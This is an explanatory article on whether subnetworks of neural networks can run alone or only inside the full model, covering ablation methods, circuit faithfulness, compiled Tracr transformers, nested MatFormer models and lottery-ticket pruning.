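# Subnetworks that run on their own and subnetworks that work only inside the full model

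## What it means for part of a network to run alone

A subnetwork is any subset of the parts of a neural network. Researchers who study language models often say that a particular subnetwork "does" a task. They say, for instance, that some two dozen parts of a model work out which name should end a sentence, or that fewer than one weight in five hundred is enough to guess the next word from the current one. Such a claim can mean that the subnetwork still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, or that it does the task as long as the rest keeps running or something else supplies the missing inputs. If the subnetwork works alone, it is a small program that somebody could copy out of the model. Otherwise, the researchers have a description of where in the model the work gets done, which may be valuable even though it doesn't give them a program they could run separately.

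Readers often have to work out whether a published result shows a subnetwork that runs on its own or one that works only inside the full model. The answer usually depends on what the experimenters used to replace the parts they removed.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, made up of small steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the result and passes the output on to the next step. The simplest common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU, the bias sets how large the weighted sum must be before the neuron outputs anything other than 0. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are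 close to the desired ones.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then uses those weights to bring over a transformed copy of the information at those positions. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

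What connects the components is the residual stream, a running sum with one list of numbers for each token. It starts out as the embedding. Every head and every MLP reads the sum as it stands, computes something, and adds its output back in. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call it a "shared communication channel running through the model". Nothing ever overwrites the stream, so its final state is simply

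final stream = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs.

At the end the model converts the final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the highest score is the prediction. (There is also a rescaling step, layer normalisation, before each component reads the stream. Most written treatments leave it out for clarity.)

Because everything goes through one sum, the output of any component can affect any later component, even one many layers on. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. They choose how finely to divide the model. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components when counted as heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted as single MLP neurons.

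### Masks, pruning and ablation

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the network to keep. Sometimes a rule produces the mask. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) test the components of GPT-2 small one by one, starting at the last layer. They disable a component, measure how much further the model's predictions on the task drift from the original ones, and permanently discard the component if the extra drift stays under a threshold.

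Other masks come from training. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, freeze the model's weights and attach to each of them one adjustable number, which a squashing function maps to somewhere between 0 and 1. Training then changes only these numbers, so as to make the following quantity small:

mismatch with the target behaviour + λ × average mask value.

The second term penalizes every weight that is kept, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. During training, the squashing function gets steeper, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. Training stops when the number of undecided values (between 0.10 and 0.90) falls below 1% of the number of clearly kept ones.

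Pruning permanently removes whatever the mask marks with a zero. Ablation is an experiment in which researchers run the model but replace a part's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. The part stays in memory. García-Carrasco and colleagues stress that a model with ablated parts is as large as before and runs more slowly, because the software has to overwrite the outputs. Researchers can therefore report a circuit (a subnetwork proposed as the mechanism by which a model does a given task) without ever building anything smaller than the whole model.

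### What stands in for the missing parts

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines running a circuit C on an input x as computing the network's output on x while holding the outputs of everything outside C, called the complement, at some assignment α. Experiments differ mainly in their choice of α. The usual choices range from completely independent of the full model to completely dependent on it.

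Components only add to the stream, so a component that outputs zero can be removed without changing the result. Chang and Bergen define their subnetworks in this way. With all other weights set to zero, the chosen weights must imitate "bigram" predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token alone. The embeddings, the final conversion into scores, and the layer normalisation are always left intact. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, these parts alone gave predictions that correlated at 0.63 with true bigram predictions, compared with 0.99 for the best subnetwork.

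Experimenters can replace each part they remove with its average output. They run the full model once over a sample of texts, store the average output of each part they mean to remove, then delete those parts and use the same stored averages in their place on every input. The full model is needed only to compute the averages. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives a reason to prefer the average to zero. A component may almost never output exactly zero, in which case a zero is a strong and misleading signal to whatever reads it, whereas the average is the best general guess at an unseen value.

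*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) averaged each head's output separately at each token position. The paper studied sentences that break off just before a name. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary". The sentences were generated from 15 templates. A given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so the averages were taken within each template to preserve grammatical information. Somebody could store the resulting table of constants and discard the rest of the model, but the entries make sense only for prompts built on that template. One extra word near the start would misalign every later entry.

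This makes the per-position average a borderline case. It matters for García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose prompts for each task all follow a fixed template. They call the stored quantity both a "mean tensor" and a "mean output vector", so it is unclear whether it holds one list of numbers or one for each position. Their subnetworks can run on sentences of any shape, though not necessarily well, if there is a single list, but are tied to the template if there is one for each position.

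**Activations from a different prompt.** Experimenters pair each test sentence with a partner that has the same form but different names, run the full model on the partner, and copy the removed parts' outputs into the run on the test sentence. Researchers call this resample ablation, interchange ablation or activation patching. Each new prompt ordinarily has its own partner, so the full model must run every time. Storing one partner's activations and reusing them for every prompt would avoid this, but the stored values would be another table of constants tied to a template.

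With **live activations**, the rest of the model runs on the same input and supplies the circuit's usual inputs, with nothing replaced. Researchers use live activations when they observe a head in the full model or disable only the circuit.

A standalone subnetwork does its task when the rest of the network is replaced with zeros or with one stored average. An in-place circuit does its task only with live activations, or with activations copied from a partner prompt, so the full model has to run to supply some of its inputs. A few papers have their own terms for this distinction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sheaf" for a subgraph that also works in isolation, with every connection outside it set to zero, and "circuit" for the looser notion.

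*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that averages and copied activations delete only what varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. The paper's example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of from training, so the correct circuit is known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Replacing its activations with zeros makes the model lose track of position, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing them with activations from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. The same model and prompts therefore have two correct circuits, and Miller and colleagues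 conclude that the replacement value partly determines what the task is. For the sentence about Mary and John, a circuit tested with zeros has to work out that a name should come next and then which name, whereas averages over similar sentences already indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose it.

### Why a stored average is a bias

Split the components into those that stay and those that go. In the full model,

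final stream = embedding + outputs of kept parts + outputs of removed parts.

Now put each removed part's average output in its place, and write b for the sum of those averages:

final stream = embedding + outputs of kept parts + b.

Because the list b is the same for every input, adding it is the same as adding a bias. The pruned model is therefore an ordinary, smaller network with a few additional biases. García-Carrasco and colleagues use this equivalence to actually remove components from the network. Removing one head deletes 4 × d × h weights, where d is the width of the stream and h is the width of the head. In GPT-2 small, this is 196,608 weights, and 768 stored numbers replace them. If several heads are removed from the same layer, their averages add up to a single list.

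In practice, the builder has to add each layer's share of b at that layer, because a head in the sixth layer of the full model reads a stream that contains only what the first five layers have added. The kept parts also read a slightly different stream from the one they read in the full model, which shifts their outputs. The argument still holds, but because of this shift, good averages do not guarantee a good result.

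The same equation explains why setting a component's output to zero so often does damage. Zeroing removes b along with the part of the signal that depends on the input, and training fitted every component to a stream that already contained b. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results in practice, and suggested that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones "as an implicit bias term".

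### A worked example

An example network has three parts, A, B and C. A takes an input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 2x. B always outputs 3. C takes both outputs and computes ReLU(A + B − 4), so the network outputs ReLU(−1) = 0 when x = 0 and ReLU(1) = 1 when x = 1.

Suppose somebody claims that A and C do the task. If we set B to zero, C computes ReLU(2x − 4), which is 0 for both inputs, and the claim looks false. If we instead replace B with its average value, 3, C computes ReLU(2x − 1), which gives the right answer for both. B only contributed a constant, which can be added to C's bias, changing it from −4 to −1. A and C, together with that one stored number, are therefore a standalone subnetwork.

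Now suppose B reads a second input u and outputs 3 when u = 0 and 5 when u = 1, so its average output is 4.

| x | u | True output | B at zero | B at its average, 4 | B from an input with the other u | B live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With the stored average, the network gives the right output in one case out of four. Its average output is also wrong, because for x = 0 the true outputs are 0 and 1, with a mean of one half, but the bend in ReLU makes the network with the stored 4 always give 0. B itself never outputs 4. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which uses averages to check its own circuits, lists among the known complaints about them that they can put the model into states it never reaches in normal use and that they remove variation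 the model may depend on. Only B's live value gives the right answer every time, so A and C are now an in-place circuit.

A per-position table can make them work under special conditions. Suppose every prompt has two tokens, and u is always 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Then a table with 3 for the first position and 5 for the second is correct for every prompt, as long as the order doesn't change.

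Copied activations are more likely to mislead. The table above shows what happens when the partner input has a different u. But an experimenter interested in x might well choose partners that differ in x and have the same u. B's output on such a partner is the same as its live output, so all four answers come out right. The experiment would then seem to show that A and C do the task by themselves, although B had processed u and passed the result on.

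Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, raised roughly this objection to most of the circuit research of the time. They compared the activations that pass along GPT-2 small's connections on normal prompts with the values that ablation puts there. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On the Mary-and-John task, the similarity was 0.943 for averages, 0.996 for activations from a partner prompt, and 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. They infer that a supposedly disabled connection can still carry a good deal of information about the task. These figures are suggestive at most, since the small remaining difference could contain everything that distinguishes "Mary" from "John". Their other result is harder to dismiss. They tested a circuit that an automatic method had found using copied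 activations. When zeros replaced the rest of the model, the circuit got 51.6% of the sentences right, while guessing between the two names gets 50%. A subnetwork that they trained with zeros in place from the start got 100%.

Yu and colleagues regard zeros as the only strict test, but the small network above is a reason for some caution. In its first version, A and C failed with zeros only because a constant was missing. A failure with zeros shows that the subnetwork lacks something it needs, but not whether that is a fixed number or a result that another part must compute for each input. To tell these apart, one must also try the stored average. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that simply cutting away everything outside a known circuit gave "disastrous results", while a search that used stored averages produced working pieces of GPT-2 small, the smallest of them 82.77% smaller than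 the original.

### Sufficient, necessary, faithful

A subnetwork is sufficient for a task if it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated. Sufficiency depends on what replaces the ablated activations. A subnetwork may be sufficient when they are replaced with averages but not with zeros, or only when they are replaced with copied activations. Only a subnetwork that succeeds with zeros or a single stored average is standalone. A test that leaves the rest of the model running shows nothing about sufficiency because, as Chang and Bergen point out, the subnetwork might be using results that other parts have computed.

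A subnetwork is necessary if the full model fails at the task without it. To test this, experimenters ablate the subnetwork and run the rest of the model. *MINAR* (2026), a study of networks trained to carry out classical algorithms, tests necessity by running the model without the circuit and sufficiency by running the circuit's weights alone. Removing a large enough part of any model does harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from ablating a random set of other components of the same number and type, and count only the excess.

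Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model in which two identical circuits run side by side, and the model answers "yes" if either of them does. Each circuit is sufficient without being necessary. Something similar happens in real models. When the team disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Such backup heads are hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested that method on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Its scores ranged from 0.60, when zeros replaced the heads' outputs, to 0.75, when averages did. The paper's own method, which disables heads in combination, scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value.

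A part can be necessary without being sufficient, like B in the network where it always outputs 3. Setting B to zero makes the network fail, so B is necessary. But without A, B and C compute ReLU(3 − 4), which is 0 for every input, so B is not sufficient even together with C. In larger models, the typical example is a head that carries out one step of a longer procedure. Necessity, like sufficiency, depends on the replacement value. If B's output is replaced with its average, 3, the network still works, so B is not necessary by that test. A necessary part also need not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that disabling the heads and MLPs selected for one task hurt that task hardly more than disabling those selected for other tasks. With one of their two selection methods, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points.

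It is tempting to think that a subnetwork which is both sufficient and necessary must be *the* mechanism. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that shows otherwise, though they introduce it for another purpose. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six nodes by XOR, and the duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. Node v₁ is sufficient because it equals x₂, and necessary because the other five nodes combine to 0. But v₂ and v₄ together also give x₂, and without them the remaining four nodes combine to 0. The two subnetworks therefore share no nodes, yet each is both sufficient and necessary.

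Chen and colleagues found something very like this in GPT-2 small. Two of their sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, share only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each gets the Mary-and-John task right 100% of the time when everything else is set to zero. Removing either one from the full model drops accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. So the full model fails at the task without the first sheaf, even though the second does the task alone and contains less than a tenth of the first's connections.

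Hence the need for a third word. A circuit is faithful if it does the task in the way the full model does it. Many papers use "faithful" more loosely, for a circuit whose score comes close to the model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio,

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated),

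so that a perfect circuit gets 1. This is a graded measure of sufficiency, and "sufficient" already covers it. The stricter sense is worth keeping separate because equal scores can come from unlike calculations. In the XOR network, v₁ reads x₂ off directly, while v₂ and v₄ get to it by way of x₁, and no test on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a subtler version. A circuit with very few connections may happen to agree with the model on the one input under study and be far from it everywhere else. Adding connections can then make the match on that input worse while the circuit as a whole comes closer to what the model computes. High scores can also turn up in the wrong place. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, a circuit selected for one task recovered more of the model's performance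 on a second task than the circuit selected for that second task.

Testing for faithfulness in the strict sense requires examining internals. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) disables one connection at a time, first in the full model and then in the circuit, and compares the effects. On four tasks, every connection that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the effect in the circuit increased almost linearly with the effect in the model. A few connections had no effect in the full model but a small effect in the circuit, which evidently relied on them once the rest of the model was removed.

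## Transformers compiled from programs and models built with nested parts

Checking whether a circuit works the way the full model does is hard when nobody knows how the full model works. People do know how some small transformers work, because they wrote a program first and converted it into weights. The parts of these models also run alone, because the builders kept them separate. These parts are the clearest examples of standalone subnetworks, and they give some idea of what one would have to find in a trained model to say that it contains standalone subnetworks too.

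### A language for what transformers can do

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language that allows only the kinds of steps a transformer can carry out. Every RASP program starts with two lists, the input tokens and their positions (counted from 0), and builds new lists of the same length from them.

Some RASP operations work on each position separately, such as adding 1 to every number or checking whether each token is an "x". They correspond to an MLP, which also handles one position at a time. To move information between positions, a program uses select and aggregate. Select compares every position with every other and marks which ones each position should draw on. Aggregate then averages a list's values over the marked positions. If each position in the list 10, 20, 30 selects itself and everything before it, the result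 is 10, 15, 20. Select corresponds to an attention head's weights, and aggregate to the averaging it does with them. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues used the language to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, and trained transformers to imitate the programs. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that writes the weights directly, without training.

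### One program, compiled

This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Tracr turns the first line into an MLP and the other two into a single attention head. It also reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, from the first layer to the last. In this model, the stream holds 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, including the token's identity and position, and one of the twelve is a constant 1. The thirteenth holds `is_x` and the fourteenth holds `fraction`, and both start at 0.

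Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. The MLP works as a lookup table that reads the token directions and writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is an x. The head then scores each position 1 if it comes no later than the current one and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, so positions that scored 0 get almost no weight and the k positions that scored 1 get almost exactly 1/k each. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result into `fraction`.

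| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, written by the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head's weights on the four positions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| `fraction`, written by the head | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

(There is also a start marker in front of the input. A softmax has to put its weight somewhere, so the marker takes it when a program selects no position.)

The compiled model has more parts than the program needs. Tracr's transformers alternate attention layers and MLPs, starting with attention, but this program needs its MLP first. The model therefore has an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP at the end, both of which output zeros on every input. Replacing their outputs with zeros, their average outputs or their outputs on a partner prompt changes nothing. Both parts can be deleted without changing any result, and no stored constant is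 needed to replace them.

The ablation value still matters for the parts that do some work. For this program, Miller and colleagues found one correct circuit when they replaced activations with zeros and a different one when they replaced them with copied activations.

Because of the reserved directions, a head that reads only its own variables is unaffected by what other parts write elsewhere in the stream. If somebody compiled two unrelated programs into one model, they could delete either one and the other would still work. This works only because Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which would rescale every direction by a factor that depends on the whole stream.

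### Known right answers, and how realistic they are

Because a compiled model's mechanism is known, it can be used to test methods for finding circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, whose method trains a mask over connections, exactly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, the running-fraction program and one that reverses a list. These tests replaced removed connections with zeros, whereas those on GPT-2 small used copied activations, so the exact recovery came under somewhat different conditions from those in which people normally use the method.

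A more general worry is that compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. They also note that the model has no superposition, which means it never fits in more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. A method might do well on such a model only because so much outside the circuit is zero. Lindner and colleagues say much the same of their own compiler, and advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

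They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model still worked with 6 numbers per token instead of 14. On a sorting program, the compressed model got nearly every answer right, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8. It had apparently stopped using a separate direction for each possible target position and encoded the position as the size of a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the model did and could not serve as an answer key.

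Gupta and colleagues train an ordinary transformer to contain a circuit chosen in advance. They assign each part of a compiled model to a component of a new transformer with spare heads. During training they run both models on one input, replace the outputs of a part and its assigned component with their values from a second input, and penalise the new model if its answer differs from the compiled one's. With this penalty alone, unassigned components also helped with the task, so they added a second penalty that applies whenever replacing an unassigned component's output changes the answer. They built a benchmark of 86 models this way, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit. In the example they plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those from normal training.

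Gupta and colleagues tested the components outside these planted circuits one at a time. Replacing a component with its average had no effect, but replacing it with zeros did. The outside components evidently supply constants, which biases could replace. The tests don't establish whether the circuits can run alone, because a standalone subnetwork has to work with all the outside components removed at once.

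The benchmark has at least changed one verdict. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between a method that tests connections one by one and a method that trains a mask over components. On the main InterpBench models the first was clearly better. I would not lean too heavily on that, to be

 fair to the second, because the InterpBench models turned out to have unusually small gradients (the signals that tell training which way to adjust a number), and mask training depends on them. Each model also does only one task. Researchers still use the approach: *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) retrains compiled models so that their weights resemble trained ones.

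### From weights back to programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from their compiled weights, using about 533,000 randomly generated programs. On new examples, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. The trained transformer was about a thousand times larger than the models it could decompile. Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that it would work on ordinary networks, whose weights are dense and unstructured.

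Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled small, ordinarily trained transformers that had each learned a single task, such as sorting or copying a list. Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a variant of RASP, with a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. This rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, the program is usually enormous, so the method then prunes it, replacing what it removes with zeros or constants. Where possible, it also replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the matching token". Huang and colleagues count a result as successful if the program matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

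They decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string. The initial programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines, which count the characters and give the most common one the highest score.

The method's success depended on whether a model could handle longer inputs than it had trained on. Models trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and were tested on inputs of up to 150. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalised to the longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets). It failed on the six tasks and languages where models did not generalise.

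These programs run without the original transformer and need no partner prompts, so gradient descent can evidently produce a mechanism that works on its own. But each model had only one skill. Huang and colleagues removed redundant parts around that skill, which is easier than separating it from thousands of others. They think language models might contain such subprograms, but leave the question open.

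### Writing programs into larger networks

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could write the weights of small game-playing networks without running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the networks are essentially compiled programs. Astra's network for the game Breakout, in which a paddle has to meet a ball, has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero, and uses 6 of its 32 first-layer neurons. Two of these neurons track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land. Two language models independently translated the weights into Python, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

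The same approach did badly on tasks whose steps nobody can write down. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and normal training gets about 97%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in language-task models that another team had released. In the 21 models it rebuilt, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. So neat, separable parts appear in networks whose writer already had a program in mind, which is little evidence of what training produces.

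Other work compiles programs into existing language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added circuits for six-digit arithmetic, without any training, to two models with three and four billion weights. The models solved 99.17% and 100% of the test problems. Layer normalisation can't be left out of an existing model, and it may rescale a signal by a factor that varies more than 250-fold. Sah's circuits carry a reference value alongside each number and divide one by the other to cancel the factor.

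The circuits also needed new directions in the residual stream, 1,140 in one model and 2,555 in the other. Sah proves that clearing space within the existing width must lose some of the signal, because a trained model's activations vary in every direction. Tracr can reserve a direction for each variable because it starts with an empty stream, but Sah had to widen the stream to keep the arithmetic separable. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) likewise puts its additions in new layers, which reproduce the calculations of a small trained network inside a larger host.

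### Language models with smaller models inside

Builders can also make extractable parts by training, if they plan for it from the start. MatFormer, a design that Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues published in 2023, nests smaller transformers inside a larger one, like Russian dolls. It relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = contribution of neuron 1 + contribution of neuron 2 + … + contribution of neuron n.

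A smaller model keeps only the first m neurons of each MLP and drops the rest. Each training step picks one of four widths at random, runs the model at that width, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The dropped neurons contribute zero to the MLP's sum, so training repeatedly applies the strictest of the ablation tests. After training, anyone can copy out the first m neurons of each MLP, together with the attention layers and embeddings, and run them as a complete model. From a model with 850 million weights, the team extracted versions with as few as 582 million, which did at least as well as models of the same size trained separately. Models that mixed wide and narrow layers also worked well, although those mixtures had never occurred in training.

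Google used this design for Gemma 3n, an open model family released in 2025 for phones and laptops. The larger version, E4B, contains the smaller E2B, and developers can also extract models of intermediate sizes.

The extracted model is standalone by any definition, but it is a general language model that does most things slightly worse than the full one. Training required the first m neurons to predict every kind of text, so it didn't push arithmetic into one range of neurons and French into another. The remaining neurons don't form a second model, because training never ran them without the first m. To extract a single skill this way, a builder would have to choose which weights will hold it before training and then keep the skill inside them, as some methods for removing dangerous capabilities try to do.

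## Lottery tickets: parts that can be trained alone

MatFormer's builders decide before training which neurons will form the smaller model. In an ordinary network nobody makes this choice, but researchers can often delete more than 90% of the weights after training without losing accuracy. Training only the small network from the start would take less computation, but people who tried this generally got worse results than with the full network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small subnetworks that do train well from the start and called them winning tickets. Researchers have since used the lottery metaphor for three claims that are easy to confuse.

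| Claim | Weights inside the mask | Weights outside the mask | Standalone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subnetwork can be trained alone | Start at their original random values, then train | Stay at zero throughout | Yes, after its own training |
| The subnetwork can be run alone as it is | Keep their random values | Stay at zero | Yes, with no weight training at all |
| The subnetwork can be trained in place | Train | Keep their values and go on running | No |

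### Training a subnetwork alone

Frankle and Carbin's procedure has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the survivors, with the removed weights fixed at zero.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) proposes that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, reaches at least the same test accuracy as the full network in at most the same number of steps. To find such subnetworks, Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They usually repeated this cycle many times, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round.

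Their simplest network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest error on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5%, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate, and with 3.6% (fewer than 10,000 weights), it was as good as the original. Three somewhat larger networks sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Their tickets were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks, and they stayed more accurate as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

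As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting values. The digit network then began to lose accuracy when 21% of its weights were left, compared with 2.9% for the original ticket, so the mask alone doesn't account for the result. The surviving weights also moved further during training than the others did, so they hadn't simply started close to their final values. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues found that a starting value matters mainly for its sign. When they gave every surviving weight in a layer the same starting size but kept its original sign, the tickets trained as well as before.

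Other researchers had removed up to 80% of the 20 million weights in VGG-19, an image network, and found that it still trained well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this. The original starting values matter only after heavier pruning, when the network has few surplus weights.

The procedure also worked poorly on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried it on ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs. The full network got 76.1% right. The supposed ticket got 73.7%, barely better than the same mask with new starting values (73.4%) or a random mask of the same size (73.1%).

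*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had introduced the remedy of resetting the surviving weights to the values they had reached a little way into training. That point was 5.5% of the way through training for ResNet-50 and 0.8% for ResNet-20, a smaller network. To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same point, showing them the data in different orders, and then blended their final weights in varying proportions. When the copies started from the random initial values of a large network, the blends did little better than guessing, so the order of the data had led the copies to quite different solutions. When the copies started from a slightly later point, the blends did as well as the copies themselves. The sparsest subnetworks matched the full network only when trained from about the point at which they began to pass this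 test.

This changes the claim, because a subnetwork that starts from partly trained weights has already benefited from training the whole network. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks winning tickets. Frankle writes in his thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, that typical image networks contain them "from an early point in training". In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) successfully reset large networks to their initial weights by using a more stable training method. But their tickets seemed to retrain to the same region of solutions as the full network, and they concluded that the pruning procedure could not have found these tickets without training the full network first.

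Resetting to an early step is still the standard method, and an expensive one. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, used it to cut ResNet-20 down to 1.44% of its weights. It took 3,058 passes through the data and gave 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own method trains a mask so that the subnetwork's outputs stay close to the full network's, and got 80.3% in 320 passes. It too starts from partly trained weights. (ResNet-20 with all its weights gets about 92%, so neither ticket is a match for it at this size.)

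A ticket that has trained alone is a standalone network, but it is not a piece of the trained model. Its weights come from a separate training run, and only the mask comes from the first one. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, show how much this can matter in a tiny network that evaluates logical formulas. They describe one run in which the mask kept the largest quarter of the weights in the main layer:

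| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network, trained | 97.8% |
| Masked network, with the full network's trained weights | 72.5% |
| Masked network, with the untrained starting weights | 85.6% |
| Masked network, retrained from the starting weights | 96.3% |

Only the second row tests whether this part of the trained model runs alone, and it has the lowest accuracy of the four. Retraining repaired the subnetwork partly by moving pieces of the logic to different neurons. Frankle and Carbin had conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training finds a well-initialized subnetwork and trains that. If this were literally true here, the mask should have worked better with the trained weights than with the random ones. Bebchuk and Shavit studied one small network, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to larger ones.

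### Running a subnetwork of untrained weights

The weights in the third row of that table were never trained, yet deleting three quarters of them was enough to make the network right most of the time. Zhou and colleagues had found the same effect in 2019. A random network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, the same as guessing. When they applied a mask from the lottery ticket procedure to the random weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. They called such masks supermasks.

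Their explanation is that masking is itself a kind of training. The procedure removes weights that finished near zero. Many of those had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero takes the random network part of the way to the trained one. To check this, they retrained tickets with the removed weights fixed at their random starting values instead of at zero, and the tickets generally did worse. The tickets did well when they set only the weights that had moved towards zero to zero and kept the other removed weights at their starting values.

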